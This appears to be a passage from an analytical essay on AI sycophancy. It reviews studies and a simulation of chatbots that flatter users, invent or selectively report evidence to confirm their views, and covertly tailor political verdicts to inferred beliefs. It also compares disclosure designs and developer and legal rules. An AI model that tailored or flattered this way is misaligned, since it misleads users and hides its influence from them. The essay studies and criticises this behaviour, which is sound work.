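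Participants rated the two sycophantic versions about as highly as the ordinary one for respect, satisfaction and trust. They gave the accurate version the lowest ratings, for example 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. Naveed and Fain didn't ask whether participants had noticed any sycophancy. The instructions for each version also changed both its tone and how much it agreed, so the accurate version may have scored lower because of its tone. Still, a user who took feeling respected as a sign of candor would have picked a sycophantic version over the accurate one.

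### One answer and nothing to compare it with

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that coworkers at a meeting can see and ridicule a person's flattery, whereas an AI model's flattery usually reaches one user in private. A coworker might also remember that the flatterer said the opposite to somebody else last week, but the user in case (c) has no such witness.

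Outsiders can detect sycophancy if they have enough information. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), nearly 600 people in two studies read other people's conversations with chatbots and rated the chatbots on statements such as "Supported A's viewpoint" and "Showed excessive flattery". They gave higher scores to chatbots instructed to flatter than to those instructed to challenge. But those readers could see the user's opinion as well as the reply. A friend reading over the user's shoulder in case (c) would see a neutral question and a competent answer, because the user's politics are in the model's memory and not in the conversation.

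Even a suspicious user can learn little from one answer. Suppose the user thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the assistant tailors its political verdicts, and that a tailoring assistant would tell them "bad idea" 70 percent of the time. How much "bad idea" should increase their suspicion depends on what they think an honest assistant would say. If they knew that it would say "bad idea" only 30 percent of the time, the chance of tailoring should rise to

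$$\frac{0.2\times 0.7}{0.2\times 0.7+0.8\times 0.3}\approx 0.37.$$

But the user opposes the increase and probably thinks the evidence supports them. If they expect an honest assistant to also say "bad idea" 70 percent of the time, they learn nothing from the answer about whether it was tailored, and their suspicion should stay at 20 percent. The more confident people are in their opinions, the less an agreeable answer looks like tailoring. To judge better, the user would need to know how the assistant answers when it doesn't know who is asking, which an audit measures but one user can't see.

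### A simulated user who knows about sycophancy

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) seeks to explain why some people become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. It tests whether a careful user who knows about sycophancy would be safe, using a simulated user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

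In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out 50 percent sure that they are. The conversation has 100 rounds, and each follows the same steps.

1. The user states an opinion, "safe" or "dangerous". She picks it at random, with probabilities that match her current confidence.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
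3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic, and reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if that means inventing evidence. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user revises her confidence in light of the report.

A naive user assumes every report is an honest random pick, so each one multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favor of the claim it supports, because $(3/5)/(2/5)=1.5$. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood, which means odds of 99 to 1. Since $1.5^{11}\approx 86$ and $1.5^{12}\approx 130$, she reaches that level once she has heard twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones.

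With an honest chatbot this hardly ever happens. With a sycophantic one, her opinions determine the reports and the reports strengthen her opinions, so the effect of an early run of bad luck can grow. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Spirals were already significantly more common at 0.1 than at 0. At 1, half of all conversations ended in a spiral, because the first opinion the user happened to state decided what she came to believe. The chatbot only backs whatever she said last, with no aim of convincing her of anything.

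Next they stopped the chatbot from inventing evidence. It could still choose which true fact to report, and this choice matters when the two pieces of evidence point in opposite directions, which happens 48 percent of the time ($2\times 3/5\times 2/5$). Another 16 percent of the time, both pieces point away from the truth. A chatbot that never lies but always flatters can support a user who says "dangerous" in 64 percent of rounds, compared with 40 percent for an honest one. Spirals became rarer, but they were still more frequent as $\pi$ rose. This version is closer to case (c), where everything the model writes about jobs and small firms may be true.

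Finally, the user is told exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its reports, but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic ($\pi$). She begins by treating every value of $\pi$ as equally likely, then updates her estimate based on whether the reports keep agreeing with her. If the chatbot flatters her most of the time, she soon notices and stops believing it, and her belief stays near 50 percent.

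Spirals were much rarer for her than for the naive user at every level of sycophancy. But when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10 to 50 percent of rounds, she still became sure of the falsehood significantly more often than with an honest chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot was right often enough to be worth listening to, and she couldn't tell which reports to ignore. A chatbot that flattered her using only true facts was even harder to detect. It raised her risk at every value of $\pi$ from 0.2 upwards, and it misled her more than the one that made things up.

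Someone who knows the strategy can still fall for it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and that the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without further evidence, the judge would convict nobody, because each defendant has only a 30% chance of being guilty. The prosecutor then orders a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works, calculates that a flagged defendant is guilty with probability one half, and convicts all 60.

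The informed user's remaining risk is small, however. Because she understands the chatbot correctly, probability theory limits how often she can be misled. If she starts at even odds, she can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the values of $\pi$ that she considers possible. So in this model, knowing how the chatbot behaves gives her most of the protection we might hope for, although Chandra and colleagues rightly add that a small increase in risk affects many people when a product has a billion users.

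A simulation like this can show that people don't have to be lazy or gullible for a flattering chatbot to mislead them, since the simulated user is neither, but not how often this happens. She has no friends, newspapers or second assistant to consult. Real users have all of these, but they reason less well, and a warning would never tell them as much about the chatbot's strategy as she knows. The simulation also measures near-certainty after 100 rounds, whereas the user in case (c) reads one answer and may become only somewhat too confident.

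### When the influence survives the warning

Chandra and colleagues mention two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusions kept growing even after they came to suspect that the chatbot they were talking to was being sycophantic. The paper also cites studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical while others accepted it. One person said the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

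Experiments on AI writing assistants suggest that warnings can fail even when nobody is deluded. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social and political issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The writers' own attitudes moved towards that side, and most of them were unaware of the bias or its influence. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the effect.

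Nudges can also keep working when people are told about them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say. The form had preselected options. The researchers told some people about this before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The preselected options still influenced what people chose.

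Telling users only that the adviser is an AI also does little. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, telling participants that a reply came from an AI didn't weaken its effect on their willingness to apologise. But the label didn't warn them that the reply might be biased in their favour.

An influence can therefore stop being covert without losing its effect, and accounts of manipulation disagree about whether it still counts as manipulation. On the hidden-influence view, someone who knows about a preselected option and leaves it in place has not been manipulated, however strongly the option affected them. On Klenk's view they may have been, if the form's designer didn't care whether it showed people any reasons. The writing assistant is harder to judge on the hidden-influence view, because the writers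 who were warned knew that it was biased but may not have known which of their opinions it had changed, or that it had changed any. If being aware of an influence includes knowing what it is doing to you, a warning may leave much of the influence hidden.

An effect that survives disclosure isn't always a bad sign. Someone who leaves a preselected option in place may have no strong preference. In case (c), the model's arguments about jobs should still count for something after the user learns of the tailoring, even though its verdict no longer does. The selection of those arguments is harder to correct for. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts did most to make attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If tailored political answers work the same way, a user who discounts the model's agreement has corrected for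 only the less influential part. To correct for the selection of facts, they would have to know what the model left out.

### Three ways of telling the user

Companies could disclose tailoring in several ways, and these differ in how much they tell the user. The wording in the table is invented.

| | Example | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "This assistant may adapt its answers to you, including on political questions." | Whether it adapted this answer, and how |
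| Notice naming the cue | "This answer took account of your subscription to a conservative magazine." | Whether the magazine changed the verdict or only the examples |
| Counterfactual answer | "Without your saved memories, the assistant would have called a moderate increase a good idea," followed by that answer in full. | Which of the two answers is better |

A general warning is easy to add, but it makes people distrust good answers along with bad ones. In the earlier example, agreement should raise a user's confidence from 50 to 73 percent if it comes from the independent adviser, but only to 54 percent if it comes from the one that usually mirrors the user. A user who has read the warning and thinks each kind equally likely should go to 61 percent, which is still too high if the assistant mirrors them and too low if it doesn't. The warning is also the same on every screen, so users will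 probably stop reading it.

Naming the cue helps users correct mistakes. Someone who gave the magazine to their father as a present can see that the model has the wrong idea about them, and which memory to delete. But the company may find it hard to write an accurate notice. Its software can record which memories it passed to the model, but this doesn't show which ones affected the verdict. To find out, the company would have to rerun the question, leaving out one memory at a time.

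Showing users the untailored answer alongside the tailored one gives them the comparison they need to notice tailoring. They can see that the verdict depended on who was asking, and they can read the arguments that the tailored answer left out. But two answers may differ by chance, so a fairer display might read, "Without your memories, 14 of 20 answers called it a good idea." The untailored answer may also have a political slant. And if people see chatbots that challenge them as highly biased, a conservative shown both answers may decide that the untailored one is the biased one, and trust the tailored verdict more than before. The display should therefore explain how the model produced each answer.

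None of these disclosures necessarily amounts to consent. A user who learns about the tailoring after reading the answer can decide how much weight to give it, but had no chance to refuse the influence. The general warning comes early enough, for instance at sign-up, but is too vague for a user to know what they are agreeing to. The notice naming the cue is more specific, but a user could accept it while thinking the magazine had affected only the examples.

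The counterfactual answer could help users consent to *later* answers. Suppose an assistant shows a new user the two verdicts on the minimum wage side by side, explains that the user's politics made the difference, and asks whether they want political answers tailored this way in future. A user who says yes knows roughly what they are agreeing to. Sun and Wang similarly want chatbots to signal clearly when they align their answers with a user's preferences, and suggest letting users set how far the chatbot adapts to their opinions. Users would still need occasional reminders, or they may forget their choice, like the student who had asked for libertarian answers.

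### Where current rules draw the line

The two best-known sets of rules written by developers limit tailoring whether or not the user knows about it. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars the assistant from changing its stance solely to agree with the user, and makes no exception for changes that the assistant announces. Case (d), where the assistant discloses the tailoring, therefore breaks that rule as much as case (c) does. However, the rule concerns users who state their position along with the question, which the user in case (c) never did. Its wording may not cover a position the assistant infers, though its purpose clearly does.

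According to the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Case (c) seems to fail this test, since "I said this because you seem conservative" would be an embarrassing thing to add to a piece of advice. The test is whether Claude *could* comfortably disclose the influence, so adding an awkward disclosure, as in case (d), doesn't turn a failure into a pass. The constitution also distinguishes sincere assertions from arguing a side at the user's request, so the conservative argument requested in case (b) isn't dishonest.

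European law requires much more. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if the techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Because the effect is enough, a company can't escape the ban just by showing that it never aimed to distort behaviour, although "purposefully" leaves room for argument about tailoring that emerged from training. The harm condition matters more here. A single tailored answer about the minimum wage would almost certainly not meet it, however well hidden the tailoring was. A pattern of such answers before a referendum might come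 closer, if someone could prove that it changed votes.

The US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, comes nearest to the distinction between requested and covert opinions. It covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "ideological neutrality", one of its two principles, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Either a request or openness is therefore enough to permit such a judgement. Case (b) meets the first condition, and case (d) arguably meets the second.

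Case (c) seems to fall under neither exception, but the order may not apply to it. If the tailoring was an unintended effect of training, the developer didn't *intentionally* build in a judgement. The phrase "prompted by" is also ambiguous. In ordinary English it suggests that the user asked for the judgement, but to an engineer the prompt is all the text the model receives, including any stored memories the software adds to the question. On that reading, a stored memory of the magazine subscription would count as prompting the judgement, and the exception would cover an opinion that the user never requested and doesn't know was tailored to them.
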